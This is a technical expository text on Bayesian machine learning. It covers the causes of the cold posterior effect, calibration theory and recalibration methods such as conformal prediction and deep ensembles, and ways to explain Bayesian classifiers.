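The first test does not single out selection as the cause. Using 50 labels makes the likelihood about 50 times as strong, much as tempering does, so the result would be the same under any explanation in which the ordinary likelihood is too weak. The galaxy test is more specific to selection. But in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021), Noci and co-authors did not find the effect in a real curated dataset, although they could produce it with artificial selection. *Cold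 Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) also concludes that selection explains only part of the effect.

Adlam and co-authors suggested a related explanation in 2020, that Bayesian neural networks overestimate the noise in the labels. This explanation, which Kapoor and co-authors developed in 2022, doesn't depend on how people collected the data. For each image, a network that gives the recorded label a probability of 99% has an ordinary likelihood only 1.24 times that of a network that gives it 80%. If the labels are almost never wrong, the user may want a larger ratio, and raising the likelihood to the fifth power increases it to 2.9. Aitchison's experiment with random label errors supports this explanation as much as his own, since adding noise to the labels makes the model's assumption about noise more accurate.

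### Data augmentation and priors

Data augmentation trains a network on randomly flipped, shifted or otherwise altered copies of each image. Over many passes, the log-likelihood of an image becomes an average over its copies, so its likelihood becomes the geometric mean of their probabilities. If a network gives "cat" 90% for one copy and 10% for another, and "dog" is the only other label, the geometric mean is 30% for each label, and the two add up to only 60%. Izmailov and co-authors pointed out in 2021 that the result is therefore not a proper likelihood, and identified augmentation as a cause of the cold posterior effect.

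Augmentation also makes it unclear how many times an image should count. If an image has five copies and each contributes a fifth of its log-likelihood, the image counts once. Treating the copies as separate images would count it five times, which is too many because the copies share most of their information. The right number is probably between one and five. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) argues that tempering the likelihood is enough to correct for augmentation.

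However, Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, built models with valid likelihoods for augmented images, and cooling still helped. Noci and co-authors found that augmentation was sufficient to produce the effect but not necessary. Wenzel and colleagues' film-review network showed the effect without augmentation.

Noci and co-authors showed that poor priors can also produce the effect by themselves, but better priors have had mixed results. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes*, priors based on data seem to weaken the effect in small models and strengthen it in larger ones.

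In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) found the cold posterior effect in deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to predict the future rewards of actions. This setting has neither data augmentation nor human labels. They tuned their method at T = 1 on one game, but lower temperatures did better even on that game. The trained weights had heavier tails than the normal prior assumed, and the prediction errors did not follow the normal distribution in the likelihood. Although this is not classification, it shows that causes specific to image datasets cannot fully explain the effect.

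### Underfitting

These explanations have underfitting in common, meaning that the ordinary posterior fits the data less closely than it should. A paper by Zhang, Wu, Ortega and Masegosa, included in the thesis *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), proves that cooling helps only if the ordinary posterior underfits, so a wrong prior or likelihood is not enough on its own.

The effect of tempering on the training data shows why underfitting matters. If L(θ) is the total log loss on those data and $\pi_w$ is the generalised posterior, then

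$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi_w}[L(\theta)] = -\operatorname{Var}_{\theta\sim\pi_w}[L(\theta)].$$

A variance is never negative, so raising w never worsens the average fit to the training data. It improves predictions for new cases only if the posterior underfit before. Selected labels, data augmentation and poor priors can each cause underfitting, so a low optimal temperature shows that the posterior underfits but does not identify the cause.

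Cooling also makes the sampled networks more alike, although a mixture often predicts better when its members disagree. Cooling probably still improves predictions because the individual networks fit so poorly at T = 1. Van der Vaart and co-authors cite a 2025 proof by McLatchie and co-authors that tempering does not affect predictive performance when the sample is large and some other conditions hold.

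### Why SafeBayes goes in the opposite direction

SafeBayes usually sets w below 1 when the model is wrong, whereas Bayesian neural networks often do better with w above 1. These results are consistent because the models are wrong in opposite directions.

In de Heide and colleagues' example, a normal model that assumes a variance of 1 needs w = 1/4 when the true variance is 4. When the true variance is 1/4, it needs w = 4, because each measurement contains more information than the model assumes.

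The weight w should also reflect how much evidence each label carries. If every message appears twice, w should be 1/2. If each image has one label that five people agreed on, the ordinary update counts five pieces of evidence as one, so w should be 5. The ordinary update gave too much credit to lucky fits in Grünwald and van Ommen's regressions and too little to fitting reliable labels in the image networks.

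Knowing that a model is wrong is therefore not enough to decide whether to raise or lower w. A single power is also a crude correction if the model overcounts some cases and undercounts others.

### When the approximation makes predictions too uncertain

A cold posterior can also correct an approximation error, even when the prior and likelihood are exactly right. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves this for linear regression. Mean-field inference makes the distribution of the weights too narrow, but it makes predictions underconfident on inputs that resemble the training data. Users had generally assumed that it made predictions overconfident.

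Consider two features that are always equal in training, with a value of +1 in five cases and −1 in another five. The noise and both weights' priors have a variance of 1. The data determine the sum of the weights quite precisely but reveal nothing about their difference. In the exact posterior, the two weights therefore have a strong negative correlation, which mean-field inference leaves out. The variances of the predicted mean are:

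| New input | Exact posterior | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), as in training | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| (1, −1), unlike training | 2.00 | 0.18 |

Cooling the mean-field posterior to T = 0.52 gives the right variance for the familiar input, but the unfamiliar input would need T = 11, so no single temperature corrects both.

The error grows with the number of features. With 1,000 identical features, scaled so the input has length 1, the exact variance after ten cases is 0.09, while the mean-field variance is 0.99, close to the prior's 1.00. In real regression datasets, Odgers and colleagues found that temperatures below 1 best matched the exact posterior on familiar inputs. On unfamiliar inputs, the best temperature was always higher, and often above 1. They also trained two small neural networks on the same data, and the one with wider layers had much wider intervals. This is only preliminary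 evidence for deep networks, and it cannot explain Wenzel and colleagues' results, which came from sampling.

In wide networks, mean-field inference can also lose the centre of the predictions. Coker and co-authors proved in 2022 that, for certain activation functions, its predictions return to the prior as the layers become wider. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, asked how much tempering would prevent this in a network with one hidden layer of M units and no nonlinearity. The temperature must fall in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$ to recover the correct mean and in proportion to 1/M to recover the correct variance, so no schedule of this kind recovers both. In their simulated example, the limits for very wide networks are:

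| Method | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1.03 | 0.25 |
| Mean-field, T = 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Mean-field, T chosen for the mean | 1.03 | 0.50 |
| Mean-field, T chosen for the variance | 2.05 | 0.25 |

This result is for regression with linear networks, and nobody yet knows whether it holds for nonlinear classifiers. Mean-field inference sometimes performs better in practice. Zhang and Randrianarisoa cite a 2024 paper by Shen and co-authors that applied it successfully to large modern networks.

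### When averaging fails under covariate shift

A closer approximation to the exact posterior does not always give better predictions, because the exact posterior can itself predict poorly on unfamiliar inputs. Izmailov and co-authors explained why in another paper in 2021. If a feature never varied in training, the data contain no information about its weight, so the posterior for that weight stays as wide as the prior. The feature has no effect on predictions while it stays constant, but it can disrupt them once it varies.

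Suppose a logistic classifier has two features. The first is informative, and the data have fixed its weight at 3. The second is a pixel that was always 0 in training, so its weight w₂ still has its standard normal prior. For an input of (1, 0), the log odds are 3 and the probability of the positive label is 95%. If a camera fault changes the pixel to 5, the log odds become 3 + 5w₂, which has a standard deviation of 5, and the probability averaged over w₂ falls to about 71%.

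The most probable setting has w₂ = 0, so a MAP classifier would ignore the pixel and still give a probability of 95%. If the pixel is truly irrelevant, averaging doubles the expected log loss, from 0.19 to 0.38. Averaging also changes the decision at a threshold of 0.8. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the label stays the same here, because the added uncertainty is symmetrical and the probability remains above one half.

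A hidden layer can remove this protection. Suppose that the log odds are now

$$\max(0,\;x_1 + w_2x_2) - 1.$$

For an input of (0, 0), the probability of the positive label is 27%. If the faulty pixel changes to 5, negative values of w₂ leave that probability unchanged, but positive values raise it, often close to 100%. The average over w₂ becomes about 54%, so the Bayesian classifier predicts the wrong label. The MAP classifier still gives 27%.

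The problem also affects combinations of features. In the regression example with two equal features, their difference was always zero, so the exact posterior kept the full prior uncertainty about the effect of that difference. Mean-field inference removed most of that uncertainty by mistake, which would make its predictions more stable if the two features differed. If a feature is constant but not zero, the data determine only the sum of its effect and the intercept, and the uncertainty about how to divide that sum matters once the feature changes.

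Cooling the first classifier's posterior to T = 0.01 reduces the standard deviation of w₂ from 1 to 0.1 and returns the probability to almost 95%. But tempering doesn't change the posterior of w₂, because the data contain no evidence about w₂ to strengthen.

Averaging can be right in such cases. If the pixel did matter, and its true weight came from the prior, 71% would be the correct probability and the MAP classifier's 95% would be overconfident. We can't tell from the training data which probability is correct, so we have to rely on knowledge about the features. A prior with a much smaller variance for the weights of constant pixels would protect the classifier against camera faults, but it would also make the classifier slower to adapt if one of those pixels turned out to be informative.

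## Whether Bayesian probabilities match frequencies

In the faulty-pixel example, averaging over the unknown weight gave a probability of 71%. That figure would match a frequency across many classification problems with the same fault if their true weights were distributed according to the prior. Every Bayesian classifier's probabilities match frequencies in a similar sense, but only if both the prior and the likelihood are right.

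### Calibration on average

Suppose that nature draws θ from the prior and then generates the training data D and a new label Y from the model with that θ. The posterior predictive probability $S = P(Y=1\mid x,D)$ depends only on the input and the data, so

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S]=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x,D]\;\big|\;S\,\big]=\mathbb{E}[S\mid S]=S.$$

The first step is the law of total expectation, and the second holds because the classifier's probabilities match those that generate the data. So 80% of the cases given a probability of 80% turn out positive, no matter how small the training set is.

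This is an average over many draws of θ. In the earlier spam example, the posterior predictive probability of spam after one spam message is 78%. If half of all senders send 90% spam and the other half 60%, then among senders whose first message is spam, the second is spam 78% of the time. If only 20% of senders are of the 90% type, that frequency is 68%, but the classifier still gives 78%.

### Dawid's theorem

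Because a forecaster sees only one sequence of outcomes, Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, considered a single long sequence of forecasts. Each day the forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day by conditioning one joint distribution Π on everything seen so far. This makes the forecaster coherent, meaning that the forecasts obey the laws of probability and no combination of bets at those odds is certain to lose. A critic then chooses test days by any rule under which the choice of each day does not depend on that day's weather.

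Let $\bar y_k$ be the share of rainy days among those selected up to day k, and $\bar s_k$ the average forecast for them. Dawid proved that if the critic selects infinitely many days, then

$$\bar y_k-\bar s_k\;\longrightarrow\;0 \quad\text{with probability one under } \Pi.$$

The proof uses the fact that, on every selected day, the difference between the outcome (1 or 0) and the forecast has an expected value of zero under Π, whatever happened before. Dividing the difference on the j-th selected day by j and adding up the results gives a sum whose variance never exceeds ¼(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), or about 0.41, so the sum converges with probability one. A standard lemma then implies that the average of the differences goes to zero.

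If the critic selects the days with forecasts near 30%, the theorem gives ordinary calibration. The forecaster is just as certain of passing if the critic selects only Mondays, or only days after rain.

Suppose the forecaster states a median for each day's temperature, and 80 of the first 100 temperatures exceed their medians. Under Π, each temperature had a 50% chance of exceeding its median regardless of the past, so the chance of at least 80 doing so was below one in a billion. Yet because of this certainty, a coherent forecaster must treat the result as bad luck and keep using medians from the same Π. Dawid concluded that recalibrating such forecasts is incoherent. This shook his confidence in coherence, because miscalibration is a serious possibility, and he also accepted Cromwell's rule, which says never to give such a possibility zero probability. He thought people should treat their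 own probabilities as they would a diagnostic program, and change them when they clearly fail.

Kadane, in a published comment, accepts the theorem but not this interpretation. Coherence requires only internal consistency, so someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day is coherent. Nobody can specify Π fully, because that would require stating in advance how they would respond to every future discovery. Finally, no finite run of bad forecasts contradicts a claim about the limit.

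The theorem also requires the forecaster to learn each outcome before making the next forecast. Suppose the spam classifier gives 78% to each of a sender's next 1,000 messages without seeing their labels. Under its own model, either about 90% or about 60% of them will be spam, so 78% is sure to be wrong as a frequency. A classifier frozen after training has the same problem with anything it did not learn.

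### Certainty under a wrong model

Dawid's theorem applies to the actual weather only if Π is right about it. Dawid showed that the forecasts are in fact calibrated if the true distribution is in the model, the data can identify it, and the prior does not exclude it or its neighbourhood. If the true distribution is not in the model, the forecasts may be miscalibrated. In the earlier example, with candidates at 45% and 95% and a true frequency of 60%, the forecasts settle at 45%, and the forecaster's prior gives this failure probability zero.

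A wrong model can also pass the usual calibration test. One of Dawid's forecasters treats days as independent and, after r rainy days out of n, gives rain a probability of (r+1)/(n+2). Suppose it rains on half of all days, but on 80% of days after rain and 20% of days after dry weather. The forecasts settle at 50%, so they are calibrated over all days. Checking only the days after rain reveals the error, because the forecasts are still near 50% but it rains on 80% of those days.

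Dawid doubted that any prior could be calibrated on every possible sequence, and Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can. In his counterexample, the true chance of rain depends on the forecast. If the forecast is 50% or lower, the chance of rain is 50 percentage points higher than the forecast, so a forecast of 30% leads to rain 80% of the time. If the forecast is above 50%, the chance of rain is 100% minus the forecast, so a forecast of 70% leads to rain 30% of the time. Weather does not respond to forecasts this way, but spammers trying to get past a particular filter might respond this way to its predictions.

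Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* argued that such failures are the normal case. His test only divides forecasts into those below 50% and the rest, and compares the average forecast in each group with the observed frequency. He proved that the sequences on which a given forecaster passes form a meagre set, which topologists regard as negligibly small. The proof uses a game in which two players take turns extending a sequence of snowy and snowless days by as many days as they like. On every turn, the second player can add a snowy day whenever the forecast probability of snow is below 50% and a snowless day otherwise, until the average error in one group exceeds a quarter. The errors therefore never settle at zero. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), Belot made the wider charge that Bayesians must be certain of eventually finding the truth even about questions where failure is typical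 in this sense.

Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, replied that the topological standard of modesty itself requires immodest credences. The sequences in which the share of heads approaches one half also form a meagre set, although a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability one. In a topologically typical sequence, the share of heads keeps swinging between almost 0 and almost 1. Anyone who gave every meagre set zero probability would have to be certain of such swings.

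Other replies change the theory or the question:

- Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, observes that Bayesians who do not require countable additivity, the rule for adding infinitely many probabilities, can be less than certain of success. Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Credences*, object that the modest beliefs proposed on this basis allow a person to become certain of a falsehood.
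- Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, takes the argument as a reason to replace precise probabilities with imprecise ones.
- Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that the worry largely disappears for large but finite numbers of observations.
- Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Pride and Probability*, shows that success is topologically typical for several natural classes of problems, but that every sufficiently complex class contains problems where it is not.

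Cisewski and colleagues' objection seems right, since ordinary coin tossing violates Belot's standard. But neither Oakes's point nor the 45% example depends on topology. A Bayesian's certainty of being calibrated follows from the prior and the model, so it is not evidence that either is right.

Dawid moved towards external tests. In *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985), he proved that any two sequences of forecasts that meet a strict calibration criterion must eventually agree. In *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* (2004), he combined personal probability with Karl Popper's idea that theories must be open to refutation. For a classifier, the practical test is to compare its probabilities with labels it has not seen.

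### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It divides the cases into bins by stated probability, and compares the average probability in each bin with the frequency:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{frequency in bin } m-\text{average probability in bin } m\big|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of cases in bin m. With more than two labels, researchers usually compute it for the top label only, and compare confidence with accuracy.

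Expected calibration error (ECE) has several flaws. Errors in opposite directions cancel if they fall in the same bin, so wide bins hide them. Narrow bins contain few cases, and chance differences then count as errors. With 20 cases in each of ten bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier has an ECE of about 7% on average. Figures from papers that use different bins or sample sizes may therefore not be comparable. ECE is also not a proper score, so log loss or the Brier score should accompany it.

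If a classifier gives each of 1,000 cases a 90% probability of being positive and 700 are positive, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 20 points. Lowering the probability to 70% reduces the ECE to zero and the log loss from 0.76 to 0.61. But the cases may come from two equally large groups with true rates of 95% and 45%. The new probability is then still wrong for both groups, and it is worse for the first group than the old one, raising that group's log loss from 0.22 to 0.40. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the classifier should label the second group negative, but no adjustment of the shared probability can do this without also changing the first group's label. Predicting each group's true rate would reduce the overall log loss to 0.44.

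### Recalibration with held-out labels

Recalibration fits a function from the classifier's score to a probability, using labelled cases held out from training. Three methods are common.

Platt scaling fits a logistic regression to the classifier's score. If the score is the log odds z, the new log odds are az + b, where a and b are chosen to minimise the log loss on held-out cases.

Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a single number T. With several labels, it divides all their scores by T before converting them to probabilities. In the example, the log odds must fall from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, so T is about 2.6. This T rescales finished predictions, whereas the temperature of a cold posterior changes the distribution over weights. Temperature scaling of a classifier's final probabilities never changes which label is most probable.

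Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error. If three equally large groups have scores of 60%, 70% and 80% and frequencies of 50%, 40% and 80%, the first two frequencies are in the wrong order. The method merges those two groups at 45% and leaves the third at 80%.

Naive Bayes was an early test case because it double counts evidence from correlated features, which makes its probabilities too extreme. In 2001, Zadrozny and Elkan grouped its scores into bins and replaced each score with the observed class frequency in its bin. They used isotonic regression a year later. In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana compared ten learning methods and confirmed that naive Bayes pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. They found that isotonic regression can correct more kinds of distortion than Platt scaling but overfits with fewer than about 1,000 held-out cases.

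In the earlier example with four copies of a test result, setting T = 4 corrects the probability from 98.8% to exactly 75%. When there is also contrary evidence, the same T lowers the probability from 94% to 67%, but the true probability is 37.5%.

A fixed score also allows a guarantee that holds even if the model is wrong. In the example, 700 of 1,000 independent held-out cases with the same score were positive. By Hoeffding's inequality, the interval 70% ± 4.3 percentage points contains the true frequency for that score with at least 95% confidence. This frequency is an average over all cases with that score, so the guarantee is compatible with rates of 95% and 45% in the two groups.

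### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage by giving a set of labels instead of a better probability. To cover the true label with probability 1 − α, the most common version has four steps:

1. Set aside n labelled cases that the classifier did not train on.
2. For each one, compute one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
3. Sort these numbers and take the one in position (n+1)(1−α), rounded up, as the threshold.
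4. For a new case, include every label for which one minus its probability is no greater than the threshold.

The guarantee holds even if the classifier's model is completely wrong. It requires only that the new case and the n held-out cases are exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally probable. The new case is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 cases, so its correct label is within the threshold with probability at least 1 − α.

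A bad classifier makes the prediction sets uninformative. In the example with 1,000 cases at 90%, if the target is 90% coverage, every set contains both labels. If the target is 69%, every set contains only the positive label. These sets cover about 70% of cases overall, which meets the target, but they cover 95% of one group and 45% of the other.

| Method | What it gives | What holds without a correct model |
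|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | A probability from a curve with two parameters | The average probability equals the share of positives in the held-out cases |
| Temperature scaling | Probabilities adjusted by one parameter | The log loss on the held-out cases is no higher than before |
| Isotonic regression | A probability from a step function | Each step equals the frequency in the held-out cases, and more cases bring it closer to the best non-decreasing curve |
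| Conformal prediction | A set of labels | The set contains the true label at the chosen rate, on average over exchangeable cases |

All of these guarantees apply only to the population that supplied the held-out cases. If the second group grows from 50% to 80% of cases, the frequency of positives falls to 55%. The recalibrated classifier still gives 70%, and the conformal sets with a target of 69% contain the true label in only 55% of cases.

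In *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, Huang (2026) calls the reliability of Bayesian learning "empirical" and that of conformal prediction "certified". The two methods can work together, because a better Bayesian classifier gives smaller conformal sets.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble averages the label probabilities of several networks of the same kind, each trained from a different random starting point. Lakshminarayanan and co-authors introduced the method in 2017. Some researchers regard it as a rough approximation to the posterior predictive, since each network is one plausible setting of the weights.

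Averaging the predictions of calibrated members does not guarantee a calibrated ensemble. Suppose two labels are equally common and two members use different features, which are independent given the label. Each member assigns 80% probability to the label its feature supports and is right 80% of the time. When both favour the positive label, the correct odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, a probability of 94%, but the average is only 80%. The ensemble is underconfident, and T = 0.5 corrects it. In practice, the members are often overconfident, so the two errors may partly cancel.

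One temperature cannot correct errors that differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, therefore scale the members' confidence and their disagreement separately. If $f_m(x)$ are the scores of member m for the labels and $\bar f(x)$ is the average over all M members, the prediction is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(1-c_2)\,\bar f(x)+c_2 f_m(x)}{c_1}\right),$$

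where softmax converts scores to probabilities. The constant $c_1$ is a temperature for each member, and $c_2$ increases or decreases the disagreement. The user chooses both to minimise the log loss on held-out cases.

For example, suppose both members of a two-member ensemble give a familiar case log odds of 2, but give an unfamiliar case log odds of 1.3 and 3.7. The averaged probability is 88% for each case, so any temperature applied to the average changes both equally. If the true frequencies are 95% and 70%, setting $c_1$ = 0.68 and $c_2$ = 2.3 gives the right probability for both. This depends on the members disagreeing more on unfamiliar cases. If they all make the same mistake, there is no disagreement for $c_2$ to enlarge.

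### Recent comparisons

*Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to predict with the same mean-field Bayesian neural networks. The one that needs the least computation uses only the mean weights, with or without temperature scaling. Another averages predictions over several samples from the posterior. The paper's own method, calibrated variance propagation, calculates how uncertainty in the weights passes through each layer, then corrects the result with scaling factors fitted to held-out labels. The table gives ECE in percentage points, followed by log loss, on ordinary test images.

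| Dataset and network | Mean weights | Mean weights with temperature scaling | Four posterior samples | Variance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 3.48 / 0.89 | 1.34 / 0.88 | 1.60 / 0.89 | 1.40 / 0.86 |
| CIFAR-100, vision transformer | 4.64 / 0.49 | 2.80 / 0.47 | 1.99 / 0.46 | 1.91 / 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformer | 6.92 / 0.63 | 1.11 / 0.58 | 1.21 / 0.61 | 0.91 / 0.56 |

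Temperature scaling did better than four posterior samples on two of the three datasets by both measures, with about a quarter of the computation, though more samples might do better. Variance propagation had the lowest log loss throughout, but it also uses held-out labels, so its advantage is not purely Bayesian. Every network in the comparison had Bayesian training, so the comparison cannot measure what that training adds over ordinary training.

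Temperature scaling was much less useful on a task that involved answering questions about images. It reduced the ECE only from 3.83 to 3.74 points, whereas averaging two posterior samples reduced it to 2.53 but lowered accuracy by half a point.

Calibration also differs from the ability to choose when to abstain. On CIFAR-100, the mean network could answer 52.8% of cases while keeping its error rate at 1%. Temperature scaling lowered this share to 51.9%, while using four samples raised it to 56.0%. On the other two datasets, using four samples lowered the share slightly.

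Heiss and colleagues tested their calibration method on ensembles of language models fine-tuned on six text classification tasks. Compared with the best existing calibration methods, it reduced the log loss by up to 15% and the size of the prediction sets by up to 20%. With their method, an ensemble of five could outperform a temperature-scaled ensemble of up to 50. These are the best cases from a preliminary version of the paper. They suggest that disagreement between fine-tuned models contains useful information that a single temperature doesn't use. But the experiments compare ways of calibrating ensembles, so they don't show whether a posterior over a language model's weights would do better than an ensemble.

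There is less recent evidence for calibration under shift. Ovadia and co-authors found in a 2019 comparison that temperature scaling worked well on test data that resembled the training data but lost much of its benefit as the shift grew, and that deep ensembles performed best overall. Heiss and colleagues warn that even after calibration, networks are often underconfident on familiar inputs and overconfident on unfamiliar ones. They illustrate their remedy with synthetic data, where disagreement grows with distance from the training cases.

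### Adding a calibration penalty to the Bayesian objective

Recalibration leaves the network itself unchanged. Huang instead adds a penalty for miscalibration to the optimisation that produces the posterior. In its simplest form, this objective is

$$\min_q\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\big[L(\theta)+\lambda\,C(\theta)\big]+D(q\,\|\,\pi),$$

where L is the log loss, C measures the miscalibration of network θ on the training data and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The result is a generalised posterior proportional to $\pi(\theta)\,e^{-L(\theta)-\lambda C(\theta)}$. Training by gradient descent requires a smooth version of C, because small changes in the weights can move cases abruptly from one bin to another.

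Updating with the penalty lacks the coherence property that Bissiri and colleagues required. Calibration is measured over groups of cases rather than case by case, so updating on two batches in turn generally gives a different result from updating on both at once. A low penalty also doesn't guarantee calibration on new data. A network that has memorised its training labels may be 99.9% confident and 99.9% accurate on them, which makes the penalty low, but still be overconfident on new data. Since C applies to each network separately, the average of several calibrated networks may be underconfident, as in the ensemble example.

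Huang tested the approach on CIFAR-100, with TinyImageNet images as unfamiliar inputs. To help the network detect such inputs, a second addition trains it to be uncertain on unlabelled data that include unfamiliar images. This conflicts with good performance on familiar images, so Huang also lets the classifier abstain when its confidence and accuracy are likely to differ. The classifier may therefore classify an image with 55% confidence if that figure is probably reliable, and reject one with 99% confidence if it is not.

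## What a person can read from a Bayesian classifier

A label probability can match observed frequencies without showing how the classifier arrived at it. People who call a Bayesian classifier interpretable may mean that a user can see how the evidence adds up, read the model's assumptions, work out what would change the label, or find out what is uncertain under the model. Small models with named variables let a user do all of these, but a Bayesian neural network shows little besides the uncertainty.

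In work on Bayesian networks, "explanation" can also mean finding the hidden causes that best account for the observations, as in *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (2014). Such explanations describe the patient or machine under study, while the rest of this section is about explaining the classifier.

### Evidence as a sum

*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) uses a naive Bayes classifier for student admissions. The base rate of admission is 30% and the threshold is 50%. Among admitted students, 96% have work experience, compared with 10% of the others, so work experience multiplies the odds of admission by 9.6, which adds 2.26 to the log odds. The table shows the calculation for one applicant.

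| | This applicant | Contribution to the log odds | Contribution of the opposite value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | −0.85 | |
| Work experience | No | −3.11 | +2.26 |
| First application | Yes | +1.25 | −0.98 |
| Entrance exam | Passed | +0.98 | −0.35 |
| Grades | Good | +2.18 | −3.39 |
| Total | Admit (61%) | +0.45 | |

A reader can use the last column to answer simple "what if" questions. If the applicant had work experience, the total would be 5.83 and the probability 99.7%. If she had failed the exam, the total would be −0.88 and the classifier would reject her.

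The statistician I. J. Good popularised these contributions under the name "weight of evidence". Other ways of dividing up a prediction give different numbers. *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier* (2023) compares the weight of evidence with Shapley values, which subtract each feature's average contribution from its actual one. Most applicants in this model lack work experience, and the average contribution of that feature is −1.19, so lacking experience would count for −1.92 instead of −3.11.

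*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) tested such explanations on ten machine learning practitioners, who used them to answer questions about a classifier that sorts news articles into six categories. Seven participants answered accurately with explanations that ruled out categories in stages. Seven participants struggled with prior class probabilities in the tutorial, and two gave wrong answers in the main study because they confused negative evidence with negative feature values. The study was too small for statistical tests and had no comparison group.

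*Explanation of Probabilistic Inference for Decision Support Systems* (2013) reports an experiment in which most of the control group neglected the prior. Seeing an explanation moved people's answers noticeably towards the correct range. Showing the base rate in its own row therefore seems useful, although people may need help to understand it.

### When one observation explains away another

In a network where features depend on each other, the contribution of one observation can depend on what else is known. Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have lung cancer and 10% have tuberculosis, independently. X-rays are abnormal in 98% of patients with either disease and in 5% of the rest. An abnormal X-ray raises the probability of cancer from 10% to 43%. If a further test finds tuberculosis, the probability falls back to 10%, because tuberculosis already accounts for the X-ray. This is known as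 explaining away. If the test instead rules out tuberculosis, the probability of cancer rises to 69%.

Log-odds contributions still add up here, but each one after the first is conditional on the evidence before it. For two observations $e_1$ and $e_2$, and hypotheses h and h′,

$$\ln\frac{P(e_1,e_2\mid h)}{P(e_1,e_2\mid h')}=\ln\frac{P(e_1\mid h)}{P(e_1\mid h')}+\ln\frac{P(e_2\mid e_1,h)}{P(e_2\mid e_1,h')}.$$

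The total is the same in either order, but the division between the two observations is not:

| Order of the evidence | X-ray | Tuberculosis test | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-ray, then tuberculosis found | +1.9 | −1.9 | 10% |
| Tuberculosis found, then abnormal X-ray | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Abnormal X-ray, then tuberculosis ruled out | +1.9 | +1.1 | 69% |
| Tuberculosis ruled out, then abnormal X-ray | +3.0 | 0 | 69% |

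So there is no single answer to how much the X-ray mattered.

Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, present a program that explains a Bayesian network's reasoning in text. It traces the paths from the evidence to the variable of interest and describes each step, using "strongly" for a change in log odds above 1 and "moderately" for one above 0.5. In cases of explaining away, it can first state the conclusion that would usually follow and then describe how the other finding changes it.

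The program presents two lines of evidence separately only if their separate effects multiply to roughly the joint effect. Suppose C is true exactly when A and B both are, and A and B are independent, each with a probability of one half. Learning that A is true triples the odds of C, from 1:3 to 1:1, and so does learning that B is true. Multiplying the two effects would give C odds of 3:1, or a probability of 75%, but C is certain when both are true. The program therefore presents A and B together.

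In a medical evaluation, users found these texts significantly more useful than those produced by another method. But the texts are based on an approximation. On seven networks with up to 37 variables, the probabilities it implied differed from those of a standard inference algorithm by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

### Turning a classifier into a decision diagram

A probabilistic classifier with a fixed threshold is a yes-or-no function of its features. In *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2003), Chan and Darwiche used this fact to convert naive Bayes classifiers into decision diagrams. Each path through a diagram tests one feature at a time and ends in a label, and different paths can share later tests.

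The admissions classifier can be drawn as a diagram that checks work experience and grades first. An applicant with both has a running total of 3.59, which the other two features can lower by only 1.33, so the classifier admits them. An applicant with neither has a total of −7.35 and is rejected whatever the other two features are. The total is −1.98 with work experience alone and −1.78 with good grades alone, but in both cases the applicant gets in only by passing the exam and applying for the first time. These two paths can therefore merge, so the whole classifier fits in a diagram with five questions.

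From such a diagram, an algorithm can find the minimal sets of features that are sufficient for a decision, whatever the values of the others. A student with all four strengths has three such sets:

- work experience and good grades;
- work experience, a first application and a passed exam;
- good grades, a first application and a passed exam.

Shih and colleagues also compiled a classifier that predicts the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes, with 91% accuracy. The compiled diagram has 630 nodes and covers all 65,536 possible voting records. For one Republican, 30 minimal sets of votes were each sufficient for his label, and the shortest had nine votes, which is a lot for a person to read. When his "no" votes were held fixed, three of his seven "yes" votes were enough for the same label.

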